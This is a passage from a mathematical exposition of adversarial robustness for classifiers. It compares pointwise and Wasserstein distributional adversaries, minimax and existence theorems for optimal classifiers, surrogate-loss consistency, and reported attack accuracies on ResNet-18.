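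Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, interpret the $W_1$ problem on finite data as a fractional knapsack problem. The adversary moves the correctly classified examples in order of their distance to an error region, nearest first, and moves only part of the last example's probability mass if the budget runs out. Examples that are already misclassified use none of the budget. Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos (2026), in *Machine Learning Adversarial Attacks using Partial Sinkhorn Optimization*, point out that pointwise attacks may waste their budget on such examples. This waste does not lower the data-perturbing risk, because that adversary cannot transfer budget from one example to another.

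The knapsack form also shows which classifiers do well against a $W_1$ adversary with a small budget $\varepsilon$. Let $\eta$ be the smallest distance from a correctly classified example to an error region. Ho-Nguyen and Wright show that when $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the worst-case risk is the clean error rate plus $\varepsilon/\eta$. The best classifier therefore has the largest margin $\eta$ among those with the fewest clean errors. Against a data-perturbing adversary, a larger margin does not reduce the risk once the margin exceeds $\varepsilon$.

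### Charging for each move

Instead of setting a limit, one can subtract the transport cost from the adversary's gain. For a class with measure $\mu$ and loss $g$, the problem again splits into one problem per input:

$$\sup_{\nu}\Bigl\{\int g\,d\nu-C(\mu,\nu)\Bigr\}=\int\sup_{x'}\bigl\{g(x')-c(x,x')\bigr\}\,d\mu(x).$$

With the earlier cost $(d(x,x')/\varepsilon)^p$ and $p=2$, moving an input to the nearest error $\varepsilon/2$ away raises the 0–1 loss by 1 at a cost of ¼, for a net gain of 0.75. The net gain is zero if the error is at distance $\varepsilon$ and negative if it is farther. Under the 0–1 loss, the adversary therefore never benefits from moving an input farther than $\varepsilon$, so the penalised risk is at most the data-perturbing risk. With an unbounded loss such as cross-entropy, the adversary can benefit from moving an input farther than $\varepsilon$.

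A continuous cost also removes the measurability problem. The expression inside the integral exceeds a number $a$ on the set

$$\bigcup_{x'}\bigl\{x:\ c(x,x')<g(x')-a\bigr\},$$

which is a union of open sets and therefore open, as in the open-ball model. The same argument applies to the dual of the $W_p$ problem. No completed measure is necessary, and countably many destinations suffice for nearly optimal attacks, so the proof does not need a measurable selection theorem.

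As $p$ grows, the penalised and average-limited problems approach the data-perturbing risk from opposite sides. With the cost $(d/\varepsilon)^p$, the net loss from a hard classifier is $\max(0,1-(D/\varepsilon)^p)$. This tends to 1 when $D<\varepsilon$ and is zero otherwise, so the penalised risk rises to the probability that $D<\varepsilon$, which is the open-ball risk. The average-limited $W_p$ adversary can reach every example with $D\le\varepsilon$, but the mass it can move any fixed distance beyond $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, so its risk falls to the probability that $D\le\varepsilon$, which is the risk from the closed expansion.

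In the earlier example, with classes at 0 and 2, a threshold at 1 and a budget of 1, the penalised risk is 0, the closed-ball risk is ½, and the $W_p$ risk is 1 for every finite $p$.

A fixed penalty and a fixed budget also lead to different training problems. A suitable multiplier $t$ turns the budgeted problem into a penalised one, but $t$ depends on the classifier. The matching $W_1$ multiplier is 2 per unit of distance if all examples are 0.5 from the boundary, and 4 if they are 0.25 away. If the learner fixes the multiplier, the average distance the adversary moves the data therefore changes with the classifier.

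### Trade-offs with ordinary risk

A classifier chosen for low adversarial risk may make more errors on clean data. In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019) show that this does not happen in two-class problems with a data-perturbing adversary if some Bayes classifier keeps the same label throughout the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around almost every input. Every minimiser of the adversarial 0–1 risk is then Bayes optimal.

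This condition does not rule out a trade-off under an average limit. In the earlier example, four equally likely examples lie at 0 and 2 with label 1, and at 3 and 6 with label 2. With a budget of ¼, the threshold at 2.5 has no errors on clean data or against a data-perturbing adversary. But a $W_1$ adversary can raise the risk to ½ by moving both middle examples to the threshold. Each has mass ¼ and moves a distance of ½, so the average distance moved over all the data is ¼, which is within the budget.

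The threshold at 3.5 misclassifies the clean example at 3, but the nearest correctly classified example is 1.5 away. The adversary can move a mass of only $\tfrac14/1.5=\tfrac16$ that far, so the total risk is $\tfrac14+\tfrac16=\tfrac5{12}$. No hard classifier without clean errors can achieve a risk this low. Any such classifier must change its label somewhere between 2 and 3, and the distances from the two middle examples to that point add up to 1. The adversary can therefore move both examples there with its budget of $\tfrac14$, which makes the risk at least $\tfrac12$.

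Mehrabi and colleagues study the trade-off under $W_2$ in three settings, assuming unlimited data. The first is linear regression with squared error, where a parameter vector $\theta$ predicts $y$ as $x^{\mathsf T}\theta$. They find

$$\text{adversarial risk}=\Bigl(\sqrt{\text{ordinary risk}}+\varepsilon\|\theta\|\Bigr)^2.$$

Moving an input by a distance $s$ changes its prediction error by at most $s\|\theta\|$. The best $W_2$ attack moves each input in proportion to its existing error, whereas a data-perturbing adversary has the same distance limit for every input. If the prediction errors are normally distributed with variance 1 and $\varepsilon\|\theta\|=0.5$, the risk is 2.25 under $W_2$ and about 2.05 under data perturbation. To lower the $W_2$ risk, the learner must shrink the coefficients, which raises the ordinary risk.

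Their second setting is classification with linear rules and two Gaussian classes that have means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. If $\Sigma$ is the identity and distance is Euclidean, the trade-off disappears. The signed distance of an example from the boundary, positive on its correct side, is normal with variance 1 and mean

$$a=\frac{\mu^{\mathsf T}\theta}{\|\theta\|}.$$

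Increasing $a$ moves the whole distribution of distances away from the boundary, which lowers the ordinary, data-perturbing and $W_p$ risks. The direction $\theta=\mu$ therefore minimizes all three, but the risks still differ greatly in size. With $\|\mu\|=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the best linear classifier has an ordinary risk of 2.3%, a data-perturbing risk of 6.7% and a $W_2$ risk of 28.3%.

Mehrabi and colleagues say in their introduction that the trade-off vanishes for Euclidean distance, but their proof also assumes that $\Sigma$ is the identity. When features are correlated, the spread of the distances depends on the direction of $\theta$, and the trade-off can return. It can also appear when the adversary is limited in how much it can change any single feature.

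Their general trade-off curves for Gaussian classes need correction. They compute the curves by minimising weighted sums of the two risks, which they justify by calling the 0–1 loss convex in $\theta$. It is not convex, so weighted sums can miss some of the best compromises. Their closed-form expression for the $W_2$ risk also contains twice the budget term that the dual gives, so it gives the risk for a budget $\sqrt2$ times as large. This makes their stated $W_2$ risk too high when $\Sigma$ is the identity, but their conclusion that the trade-off vanishes in that case still holds.

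The third setting is regression with a two-layer network whose first layer is random and fixed. Mehrabi and colleagues used an approximation for small budgets to compute trade-off curves for networks with ten-dimensional inputs and 250 to 1,000 hidden units. Both risks fell as the networks became wider, but the trade-off remained.

### How the gap grows with a small budget

Mehrabi and colleagues take their approximation from earlier work on robust optimisation. For a sufficiently smooth loss $\ell$ and $1<p\le\infty$, the increase in risk is

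$$\varepsilon\,\bigl(\mathbb E\|\nabla_x\ell\|_*^{\,q}\bigr)^{1/q}+O(\varepsilon^2),\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual of the norm that measures movement. For $W_\infty$, and hence for data perturbation, $q=1$ and the formula uses the average size of the gradient. For $W_2$ it uses the root mean square, which is larger unless the gradient has the same size at almost every example. The $W_2$ adversary gains by moving inputs farther where the loss is more sensitive, but both increases are proportional to $\varepsilon$.

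For the 0–1 loss, the two risks can even grow at different rates as $\varepsilon$ increases. Suppose the distances of correctly classified examples from the error region have density $\rho>0$ near zero. A data-perturbing adversary can move a mass of about $\rho\varepsilon$ into the error region. A $W_1$ adversary can move all examples within some distance $s$ of it, which changes the distribution by a $W_1$ distance of about $\rho s^2/2$. Setting this equal to $\varepsilon$ gives $s=\sqrt{2\varepsilon/\rho}$ and an additional risk of about $\sqrt{2\rho\varepsilon}$. With $\rho=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the data-perturbing adversary adds about one percentage point of error and the $W_1$ adversary adds about 14.

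### Experiments on neural networks

Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, developed attacks that perturb some inputs more than others and include two standard pointwise attacks as special cases. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, compared $W_1$, $W_2$ and $W_\infty$ attacks on the same networks. They first searched for misclassified inputs near each image, then chose how much of the image's probability mass to move to those inputs.

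The table gives the lowest accuracy found for one ResNet-18, a common type of image classifier, on each of three image data sets. The distance is the largest change to any pixel value, where pixel values range from 0 to 1.

| Data set | Budget | Clean accuracy | Under W∞ | Under W₂ | Under W₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 84.59% | 55.54% | 25.19% | 12.89% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 65.45% | 27.68% | 4.09% | 0.00% |
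| ImageNet | 4/255 | 52.92% | 25.26% | 2.65% | 0.00% |

The search may miss better attacks, so the true worst-case accuracy can be even lower. Changes made under equal budgets can also differ in how visible they are. Le and colleagues searched up to four times the budget from each original image, or up to 32/255 per pixel for the CIFAR data sets, so some of the additional damage comes from changes that a person is more likely to notice.

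The risk also depends on how the attack allocates its budget. For $p=2$, Le and colleagues took the points found by an existing distributional attack, added refined versions of them and points from a larger search radius, and optimised the mass sent to each point. This reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 46.71% to 31.42%. For $p=\infty$, accuracy changed by at most 0.06 percentage points, as one would expect when each image has its own limit.

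Training against one adversary also does not necessarily help equally against the other. TRADES is a training method that balances ordinary error against the sensitivity of a network's output to small perturbations. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) adapts it from pointwise attacks to distributional ones. For any finite $p$, the $W_p$ risk is an upper bound on the data-perturbing risk for the same loss, but lowering this bound does not necessarily lower the data-perturbing risk.

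Cross-entropy, a common training loss, can rank classifiers differently from robust error. Le and colleagues prove that a classifier with almost 100% robust error can have a lower worst-case cross-entropy than one with no robust errors. This can happen if the first is barely wrong on most examples and very confident on the rest, while the second is barely right on all of them. The result holds for every $p$, including $p=\infty$, so it applies to both kinds of adversary.

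### Divergences that only reweight the data

Robust optimisation also uses limits that ignore the distance between inputs. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\tilde\mu\,\|\,\mu)=\int\ln\frac{d\tilde\mu}{d\mu}\,d\tilde\mu,$$

which is infinite if $\tilde\mu$ puts any mass where $\mu$ has none. The adversary can make some existing examples more common and others rarer, but cannot create a new image by changing a few pixels. If a classifier is correct on all the data, this adversary causes no errors at any finite budget, even if every example lies just beside the decision boundary.

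Neither adversary is a special case of the other, because a distribution-perturbing adversary can also raise the risk when a data-perturbing one cannot. Suppose a classifier errs on 10% of the examples and the others are far from the boundary. A data-perturbing adversary with a small budget leaves the risk at 10%, while a distribution-perturbing adversary with a divergence budget of about 0.044 can double the weight of the errors and raise the risk to 20%.

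For the 0–1 loss, reweighting gives the learner little reason to choose a different classifier. The adversary does best by giving more weight to misclassified examples and less to correctly classified ones. The resulting risk depends only on the original error rate and never decreases as that rate rises, so a classifier with the lowest ordinary risk also has the lowest worst-case risk. Ho-Nguyen and Wright describe a similar finding by Hu and co-authors, who proposed a different set of distributions for this reason.

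Some divergences, such as total variation distance, let the adversary move mass away from the existing data. A limit of $\eta$ on this distance lets the adversary move a fraction $\eta$ of the mass anywhere. But this limit does not include data perturbation either, because if all the mass is at one point, shifting it by even a tiny amount produces a total variation distance of 1.

### What the adversary knows

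In the usual definitions, both adversaries know the fitted classifier, but the distribution-perturbing adversary does not need to see the test example. Pydi and Jog describe this adversary as drawing a new input that is independent of the original, given the label. This difference does not affect the risk under $W_\infty$, as explained earlier.

Hiding the label from the adversary can lower the risk. Suppose an input has label 1 with probability 0.7 and label 2 with probability 0.3, and the adversary can move it either to a point that a hard classifier labels 1 or to one that it labels 2. An adversary who sees the label can always cause an error, but one who sees only the input can cause an error at most 70% of the time, by moving the input to a point that the classifier labels 2.

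*Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (Peng and Yang, 2025) uses an adversary who does not see the future response, and measures error against the true regression function rather than the noisy response. For absolute error, the paper shows that letting the adversary see the response, and measuring error against it, increases the error by at most the average size of the noise.

Unlike an adversary who attacks future inputs, a poisoning adversary corrupts the training data before the classifier exists. In poisoning, it matters whether the adversary sees the sample. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, compare two such adversaries. The adaptive one sees the sample and may change it as long as the average cost of the changes is at most 1. The oblivious one must replace the distribution before sampling, through a coupling whose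 expected cost is at most 1.

The oblivious adversary is therefore a distribution-perturbing adversary acting on the training data. A transport cost of $(d/\varepsilon)^p$ gives the $W_p$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$, and the 0–∞ cost gives the $W_\infty$ ball.

Blanc and Valiant show that an algorithm that works against the oblivious adversary can also be made to work against the adaptive one. If it needs $n$ examples, one collects a larger sample of size $m$ and runs the algorithm on $n$ of them chosen at random. The adaptive adversary sees all $m$ examples but cannot know which ones the algorithm will use. To keep the difference in any test's success probability below $\delta$, it is enough that

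$$m=O\!\left(\frac{n^4(\ln k)^2}{\delta^4}\right),$$

where $k\ge2$ is the largest number of values to which the adversary may change one example. Continuous data must first be rounded to finitely many values.

An adaptive adversary can require a larger sample than an oblivious one. Blanc and Valiant consider estimating how many values a uniform distribution can take when the adversary may delete examples. If there are up to $M$ possible values, about $\sqrt M$ examples suffice against the oblivious adversary, apart from logarithmic factors, but about $M$ are needed against the adaptive one. They also report later work showing that a task on an infinite domain can be solved from finitely many examples if an oblivious adversary adds data, but not if an adaptive one does.

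Their equivalence assumes that both adversaries may make the same kinds of changes. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) compares an adversary who corrupts a random subset of the training examples with one who chooses the subset. If an efficient algorithm must work for every data distribution, the two adversaries are equivalent at the same noise rate. For a fixed distribution, the paper shows that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, the noise rates efficient algorithms can tolerate from the two adversaries may differ by an arbitrarily large factor.

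## What has the distributional form made it possible to prove?

The distribution-perturbing adversary, when limited in $W_\infty$ distance, causes the same risk as the data-perturbing one for every Borel classifier. The distributional form therefore adds nothing when the classifier is given. It helps in finding the best classifier, because once the adversary chooses a replacement distribution, the learner faces an ordinary classification problem.

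### Why minimising input by input fails

Suppose there are two classes, and let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that input $x$ has label 1. Without an adversary, predicting label 1 at $x$ has an expected loss of $1-\eta(x)$, and predicting label 2 has an expected loss of $\eta(x)$. The learner's prediction at one input doesn't affect the loss at another, so it picks the label with the smaller expected loss at each input.

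With an adversary, the label a classifier gives one point affects the loss at every input within $\varepsilon$ of it. Awasthi and colleagues stress that one must therefore reason about the pattern of labels across the whole space. In the earlier example, none of the four data points lies at 2.5, so without an adversary the label there doesn't affect the loss. With a budget of 1, labeling that point 2 lets the adversary cause an error on the class 1 example at 2, and labeling it 1 lets the adversary cause an error on the class 2 example at 3.

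The distributional form suggests a way around this, which is to change the order of play. For replacement distributions $\tilde\mu$ within the budget,

$$\sup_{\tilde\mu}\ \inf_f\ R(f,\tilde\mu)\ \le\ \inf_f\ \sup_{\tilde\mu}\ R(f,\tilde\mu).$$

The right side is the robust problem, in which the learner commits first and the adversary responds. On the left side, the adversary commits first and the learner responds with the Bayes classifier for $\tilde\mu$, which it can find separately for each input. The inequality holds because moving second is never a disadvantage. A minimax theorem gives conditions under which the two sides are equal.

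### The minimax theorem for two classes

Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the distributions of inputs in two equally common classes. Let $D$ be the least mass that any coupling of them must move farther than $2\varepsilon$:

$$D=\min_{\pi}\ \pi\bigl\{(x,x') : d(x,x')>2\varepsilon\bigr\}.$$

Pydi and Jog show that both sides of the inequality then equal

$$\tfrac12(1-D).$$

The formula for the lowest risk dates from 2019, when Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal also published it, and the minimax theorem came later. Two short arguments prove both results in Euclidean space.

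The first argument constructs a strategy for the adversary from a coupling of the two classes that moves only a mass of $D$ farther than $2\varepsilon$. The coupling pairs the remaining $1-D$ of class 1 with an equal mass of class 2, and the two inputs in each pair are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart. The adversary moves both to their midpoint, which is within $\varepsilon$ of each, and leaves all other inputs in place. The two classes now share a mass of $1-D$ on which no classifier can tell them apart, so their error rates add up to at least $1-D$. Each class has probability ½, so the risk is at least $\frac12(1-D)$, even when the classifier is chosen after the adversary moves.

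The second argument gives the learner a strategy. By a theorem of Strassen, $D$ is also the supremum, over closed sets $A$, of

$$p_1(A)-p_2\bigl(\{x: d(x,A)\le2\varepsilon\}\bigr).$$

Given such a set, the learner assigns label 1 to the thickened set $A^{\oplus\varepsilon}$ and label 2 to everything else. The class 1 examples in $A$ are safe, because no permitted move takes them out of $A^{\oplus\varepsilon}$. A class 2 example can reach $A^{\oplus\varepsilon}$ only if it is within $2\varepsilon$ of $A$. The risk is therefore at most

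$$\tfrac12\Bigl(1-p_1(A)+p_2\bigl(\{x: d(x,A)\le2\varepsilon\}\bigr)\Bigr),$$

which comes as close as we like to $\frac12(1-D)$ for a suitable $A$. The adversary can thus force a risk of $\frac12(1-D)$ by moving first, and the learner can hold the risk arbitrarily close to that value by moving first, so the two sides are equal.

The adversary's strategy requires midpoints. Pydi and Jog assume that midpoints exist when they prove the minimax theorem outside Euclidean space, but they state their formula for the lowest risk for all Polish spaces, and it can fail in those without midpoints. For example, if the space has only two points, at distance 1 with one class at each, and the budget is 0.6, the adversary cannot move anything, so the lowest risk is 0. But the distance between the points is less than twice the budget, 1.2, so $D=0$ and the formula gives ½.

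If the classes are not equally common, the lowest risk is the largest mass of class 1 that one can pair with an equal mass of class 2, with paired points at most $2\varepsilon$ apart. Pydi and Jog prove this by extending Strassen's theorem to measures of unequal mass. With four data points and a budget of 1, only the examples at 2 and 3 have different labels and lie within distance 2 of each other. Each has mass ¼, so the lowest risk is ¼, as we found earlier.

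### Two overlapping classes

Suppose two classes are equally common, with class 1 uniform on [0, 1] and class 2 uniform on [0.5, 1.5]. The intervals overlap from 0.5 to 1, where each class has half its mass, so the lowest risk without an adversary is 0.25.

Now let $\varepsilon=0.1$. Class 1 examples below 0.3 are more than 0.2 from every class 2 example, so any coupling must move at least 0.3 of the mass farther than 0.2. We can pair each remaining class 1 example at $x$ with a class 2 example at $x+0.2$, so the rest of the mass need not move farther than 0.2. Therefore $D=0.3$, and the lowest risk is $\frac12(1-0.3)=0.35$.

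The adversary can force a 35% error rate by shifting class 1 right by 0.1 and class 2 left by 0.1. The shifted classes overlap from 0.4 to 1.1, an interval that contains 0.7 of each class's mass. The learner can limit the error rate to 35% with a threshold at 0.75, assigning label 1 below it and label 2 above it. The adversary can then cause errors only on class 1 examples from 0.65 to 1 and class 2 examples from 0.5 to 0.85, which make up 35% of each class.

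Every threshold from 0.4 to 1.1 is optimal, including the one at 0.75. Within this range, moving the threshold to the right lowers the error on class 1 by exactly as much as it raises the error on class 2, so the risk stays at 0.35. The same adversarial shift is an optimal attack against all of these thresholds.

### Proofs that an optimal classifier exists

The learner's strategy above produces classifiers whose risk is close to the infimum, but it does not show that any classifier attains it. Pydi and Jog's theorems for general spaces leave this open. For Euclidean space they prove more, using the inequality

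$$\mu\bigl((A\cup B)^{\oplus\varepsilon}\bigr)+\mu\bigl((A\cap B)^{\oplus\varepsilon}\bigr)\ \le\ \mu(A^{\oplus\varepsilon})+\mu(B^{\oplus\varepsilon}).$$

This inequality follows from the earlier observations about thickening unions and intersections. In 1973 Peter Huber and Strassen showed how to choose optimally between two uncertain hypotheses when the uncertainty obeys an inequality of this kind, and Pydi and Jog apply their theory. The inequality also directly implies that if the learner has two optimal regions $A$ and $B$ for label 1, then their union and intersection are optimal too.

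Pydi and Jog let the learner choose any Lebesgue measurable region, but the risk of such a region can be undefined, as explained earlier. In *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, Frank and Niles-Weed (2023) say the theorem assumes that both classes have densities, though Pydi and Jog do not state this. Frank and Niles-Weed prove a version that does not need this assumption and gives a Borel optimal classifier.

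Awasthi and colleagues had proved existence without any replacement distributions. They take a sequence of regions $A_n$ for label 1 whose risks approach the infimum, and propose as the optimum the set $A$ of points that belong to infinitely many of them. Fatou's lemma, a standard inequality, shows that the error on class 1 does not rise in the limit. The error on class 2 is harder to control. If the regions alternate between two shapes, for example, $A$ contains both shapes. A class 2 example that the adversary can move into only one of the shapes is then misclassified under $A$ but under only half of the $A_n$.

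Awasthi and colleagues avoid this by choosing a subsequence along which the thickened regions converge everywhere except on a set of zero volume. That set doesn't affect the argument if class 2 has a density, and if only class 1 has one, the two classes can swap roles. This is why the corrected theorem assumes a density for at least one class. The optimal region is universally measurable, so the proof uses their theorem about thickening universally measurable sets. That theorem has the gap explained earlier, but the gap doesn't affect the proof if both classes have densities.

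The direct method also shows that some optimal region for label 1 is a union of closed balls of radius $\varepsilon$, because shrinking a region by $\varepsilon$ and then thickening it by the same amount never raises the risk.

For open balls, Bungert, García Trillos and Murray proved in 2021 that an optimal hard classifier exists for two classes at every budget, as García Trillos and colleagues report. Their approach is also pointwise, and it starts by splitting the worst loss in two:

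$$\sup_{d(x,x')<\varepsilon}\bigl(1-f_i(x')\bigr)=\bigl(1-f_i(x)\bigr)+\sup_{d(x,x')<\varepsilon}\bigl(f_i(x)-f_i(x')\bigr).$$

Averaged over the data, the first term is the ordinary risk, and the second measures how far the probability of the true label can fall at nearby points. For a hard classifier with a smooth boundary, and classes with smooth densities, the second term is approximately $\varepsilon$ times the length of the boundary, weighted by the density of the data there. In the example with overlapping classes, the threshold at 0.75 has an ordinary risk of 0.25. Each class contributes a density of ½ at the threshold, so the second term is $0.1\times(\frac12+\frac12)=0.1$, and the total is again 0.35.

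García Trillos and colleagues explain that the method of Bungert and co-authors does not easily extend beyond two classes. It modifies the probability of one label at a time, and with three or more labels the modified probabilities can add up to more than 1.

### A saddle point for any number of classes

The distributional form made it possible to go beyond two classes. In 2023 García Trillos and colleagues proved that there are a Borel soft classifier $f^*$ and a replacement distribution $\tilde\mu^*$ that form a saddle point. With the 0–∞ cost, this means that

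$$R(f^*,\tilde\mu)\ \le\ R(f^*,\tilde\mu^*)\ \le\ R(f,\tilde\mu^*)$$

for every Borel classifier $f$ and every replacement $\tilde\mu$ within the budget. Neither side can gain by changing its choice alone. The theorem covers any finite number of classes and does not assume densities. It does require every bounded set to have a compact closure, which is true in Euclidean space but not in infinite-dimensional spaces.

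As noted earlier, the known formula for an optimal classifier gives a Borel function under any continuous cost, but may not under the 0–∞ cost. García Trillos and colleagues therefore approximate the 0–∞ cost from below by continuous ones. In Euclidean space, their approximations are

$$c_n(x,\tilde x)=n\,\min\bigl\{\max(d(x,\tilde x)-\varepsilon,\,0),\ 1\bigr\}.$$

Moves of length at most $\varepsilon$ still incur no penalty. Beyond $\varepsilon$, the penalty rises steeply with distance until it reaches $n$, so the penalty for any fixed move longer than $\varepsilon$ tends to infinity as $n$ grows.

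For each $n$, the companion optimisation problem mentioned earlier has continuous solutions $g_i^n$, one per class, with values between 0 and 1. They yield an optimal classifier for the cost $c_n$:

$$f_i^n(\tilde x)=\max\Bigl\{\sup_x\bigl(g_i^n(x)-c_n(x,\tilde x)\bigr),\ 0\Bigr\},$$

where $x$ ranges over the support of $\mu_i$. This function is Borel because $c_n$ is continuous. The formula also guarantees that $f_i^n(\tilde x)\ge g_i^n(x)$ whenever $\tilde x$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. In other words, $g_i^n(x)$ is a level of confidence in label $i$ that the adversary cannot break by moving $x$ within its budget.

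Now let $n$ grow. Along a subsequence, the functions $g_i^n$ converge in an average sense to limits $g_i^*$, and García Trillos and colleagues show that the lowest distributional risk under the 0–∞ cost is

$$1-\sum_{i=1}^K\int g_i^*\,d\mu_i.$$

They define $f_i^*(\tilde x)$ as the upper limit of the sequence $f_i^n(\tilde x)$, which makes $f_i^*$ Borel.

This last step needs a small repair. At some input, the probability of label 1 might be high for even $n$ and that of label 2 high for odd $n$, in which case the two upper limits would add up to more than 1. García Trillos and colleagues do not rule this out in their May 2023 preprint. One can avoid the problem by averaging before taking the limit. A result known as Mazur's lemma provides weighted averages of the $g_i^n$, with the same weights for every class, that converge to $g_i^*$ almost everywhere. Apply these weights to the classifiers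 $f^n$ and take lower limits instead of upper ones. Lower limits of probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, and the learner can assign any shortfall to any label. The guarantee carries over to the limit. For almost every $x$ under $\mu_i$,

$$f_i^*(\tilde x)\ge g_i^*(x)\quad\text{whenever } d(x,\tilde x)\le\varepsilon.$$

The inequality also extends the result to the closed-ball model. It implies that the worst loss in the closed ball around $x$ is at most $1-g_i^*(x)$, so the closed-ball risk of $f^*$ is no higher than the lowest distributional risk. No Borel classifier has a closed-ball risk below that value, because a classifier's closed-ball risk is never below its distributional risk. The argument uses only this easy half of the identity between the two models, so it does not require measurable selection. García Trillos and colleagues argue slightly differently, showing that a better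 closed-ball classifier would lead to a better solution of the companion problem.

As explained earlier, $f^*$ is then also optimal for open balls at all but countably many budgets. The theorem of Bungert et al. covers the remaining budgets when there are two classes, but neither theorem covers them when there are three or more.

### When hard classifiers are enough

The saddle-point theorem gives a soft classifier. With two classes, some hard classifier is equally good. Given a soft classifier $f$ and a number $t$ between 0 and 1, let $f^t$ be the hard classifier that assigns label 1 where $f_1\ge t$ and label 2 elsewhere. Then

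$$R_\varepsilon(f)=\int_0^1R_\varepsilon(f^t)\,dt.$$

The same attack works for all thresholds. To attack a class 1 example, the adversary picks the point within reach where $f_1$ is lowest. If $f_1$ is below a threshold $t$ anywhere within reach, it is below $t$ at this point (or at one with nearly the same value, if there is no lowest). The soft risk is therefore an average of the hard risks across thresholds. If $f$ is optimal, none of these hard risks can be below the average, so almost all of them equal it. García Trillos and colleagues conclude that an optimal Borel hard classifier exists for two classes in the closed-ball model.

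They note that hard classifiers may do worse than soft ones when there are more than two classes. Three data points are enough to show this. The points, one from each class, lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 2. Each has mass ⅓, and the budget is 1. The closed balls of radius 1 around any two corners touch at the midpoint of the side between them, and no point is within distance 1 of all three corners.

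A hard classifier assigns one label to each midpoint, so it misclassifies at least one of the two classes whose examples the adversary can move there. Any two classes share a midpoint, so the adversary can cause errors on all but at most one class, and the risk is at least ⅔. A soft classifier can assign probability ½ to each of the two labels at every midpoint, and probability 1 to the correct label everywhere else the adversary can move an example. The worst loss on each example is then ½, so the risk is ½.

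No soft classifier can guarantee a risk below ½. The adversary can send half of each example's mass to each of the two midpoints it can reach. Every midpoint then holds equal masses of two classes, so even the Bayes classifier has a risk of ½. With hard classifiers, the risk therefore depends on the order of play. It is ½ if the adversary commits first and ⅔ if the learner does.

Even with two classes, hard classifiers can do worse than soft ones when the adversary is penalised for each move instead of facing a limit. Put one class at 0 and the other at 1, each with mass ½, and let the penalty for a move equal its length. The soft classifier whose probability for label 1 falls linearly from 1 at 0 to 0 at 1 has a penalised risk of zero, because the penalty for each move cancels the error it adds. A hard classifier must switch labels at some point $t$ between 0 and 1. The adversary then has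 a net gain of $1-t$ on one class and $t$ on the other, which gives a penalised risk of ½ when each class is weighted by its mass. This is consistent with an earlier theorem, cited by Pydi and Jog, that a game with a penalised adversary can have no equilibrium.

### Surrogate losses

In practice, training rarely minimises the 0–1 loss itself, because doing so is computationally intractable in general. With two classes, a network usually produces a score $s(x)$, and the classifier assigns label 1 where the score is positive and label 2 elsewhere. Training then minimises a more convenient surrogate loss, $\varphi(s)$ for class 1 and $\varphi(-s)$ for class 2, where $\varphi$ decreases towards zero as its argument grows. The adversarial surrogate risk is

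$$R^{\varphi}_\varepsilon(s)=\int\sup_{d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\varphi\bigl(s(x')\bigr)\,d\mu_1(x)+\int\sup_{d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\varphi\bigl(-s(x')\bigr)\,d\mu_2(x).$$

In 2022 Frank and Niles-Weed proved a minimax theorem for such losses on Euclidean space. Let

$$C_\varphi(\eta)=\inf_{a}\bigl\{\eta\,\varphi(a)+(1-\eta)\,\varphi(-a)\bigr\}$$

be the lowest expected loss at an input whose label is 1 with probability $\eta$. Then

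$$\inf_s R^\varphi_\varepsilon(s)=\max_{\tilde\mu}\int C_\varphi\bigl(\tilde\eta(x)\bigr)\,d(\tilde\mu_1+\tilde\mu_2)(x),$$

where $\tilde\eta(x)$ is the probability of label 1 at $x$ after the attack. The right side is again a problem that the learner solves input by input. The theorem needs no densities, and $\varphi$ need not be convex.

The proof substitutes two separate functions for $\varphi(s)$ and $\varphi(-s)$, requiring only that they satisfy the inequalities $C_\varphi$ imposes, which makes the problem convex. Classical duality theory then turns the minimisation into a maximisation over measures. By the converse identity at the end of the section on equality of the two risks, these measures are exactly the replacements within $W_\infty$ distance $\varepsilon$. Frank and Niles-Weed also show that a Borel score attains the infimum if it may take infinite values. Li and Telgarsky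 proved existence at about the same time by building the score from known results about optimal hard classifiers.

Frank and Niles-Weed also show that a score and an attack are both optimal exactly when the attack does the greatest possible damage to that score and the score minimises the ordinary surrogate loss at almost every input of the attacked data. Any optimal attack is therefore a best attack against every optimal score. Some attacks are optimal for all such surrogate losses at once.

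They suggest that this may explain transfer attacks, in which altered inputs that fool one network also fool another. However, the theorem concerns exact minimisers over all Borel scores, and applying it to real networks relies on the hope that they come close to the minimum. Frank and Niles-Weed describe calculating these optimal attacks as an open problem.

### Why convex losses can fail

A surrogate loss is consistent if, for every data distribution, driving its risk to the minimum does the same for the classification risk. Without an adversary, a convex loss is consistent exactly when it is differentiable at zero and has a negative slope there, a condition that most losses used in practice meet. Meunier and colleagues showed in 2022 that no convex loss is consistent for adversarial risks. Their counterexample, as Frank and Niles-Weed present it, uses two classes with identical distributions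 and a budget large enough to move any input to any other.

The overlapping classes from before are a less extreme example. One possible score function gives inputs below 0.4 a large positive score, inputs above 1.1 a large negative score, and inputs in the band between them a score of 0. The adversary can move 70% of each class into the band, where the loss is $\varphi(0)$, and can barely increase the loss on the rest. The surrogate risk is therefore close to $0.7\,\varphi(0)$. For a convex loss, no score function can have a risk below $0.7\,\varphi(0)$, because the shift described earlier makes the two classes equally likely throughout the band, and the average of $\varphi(a)$ and $\varphi(-a)$ is at least $\varphi(0)$.

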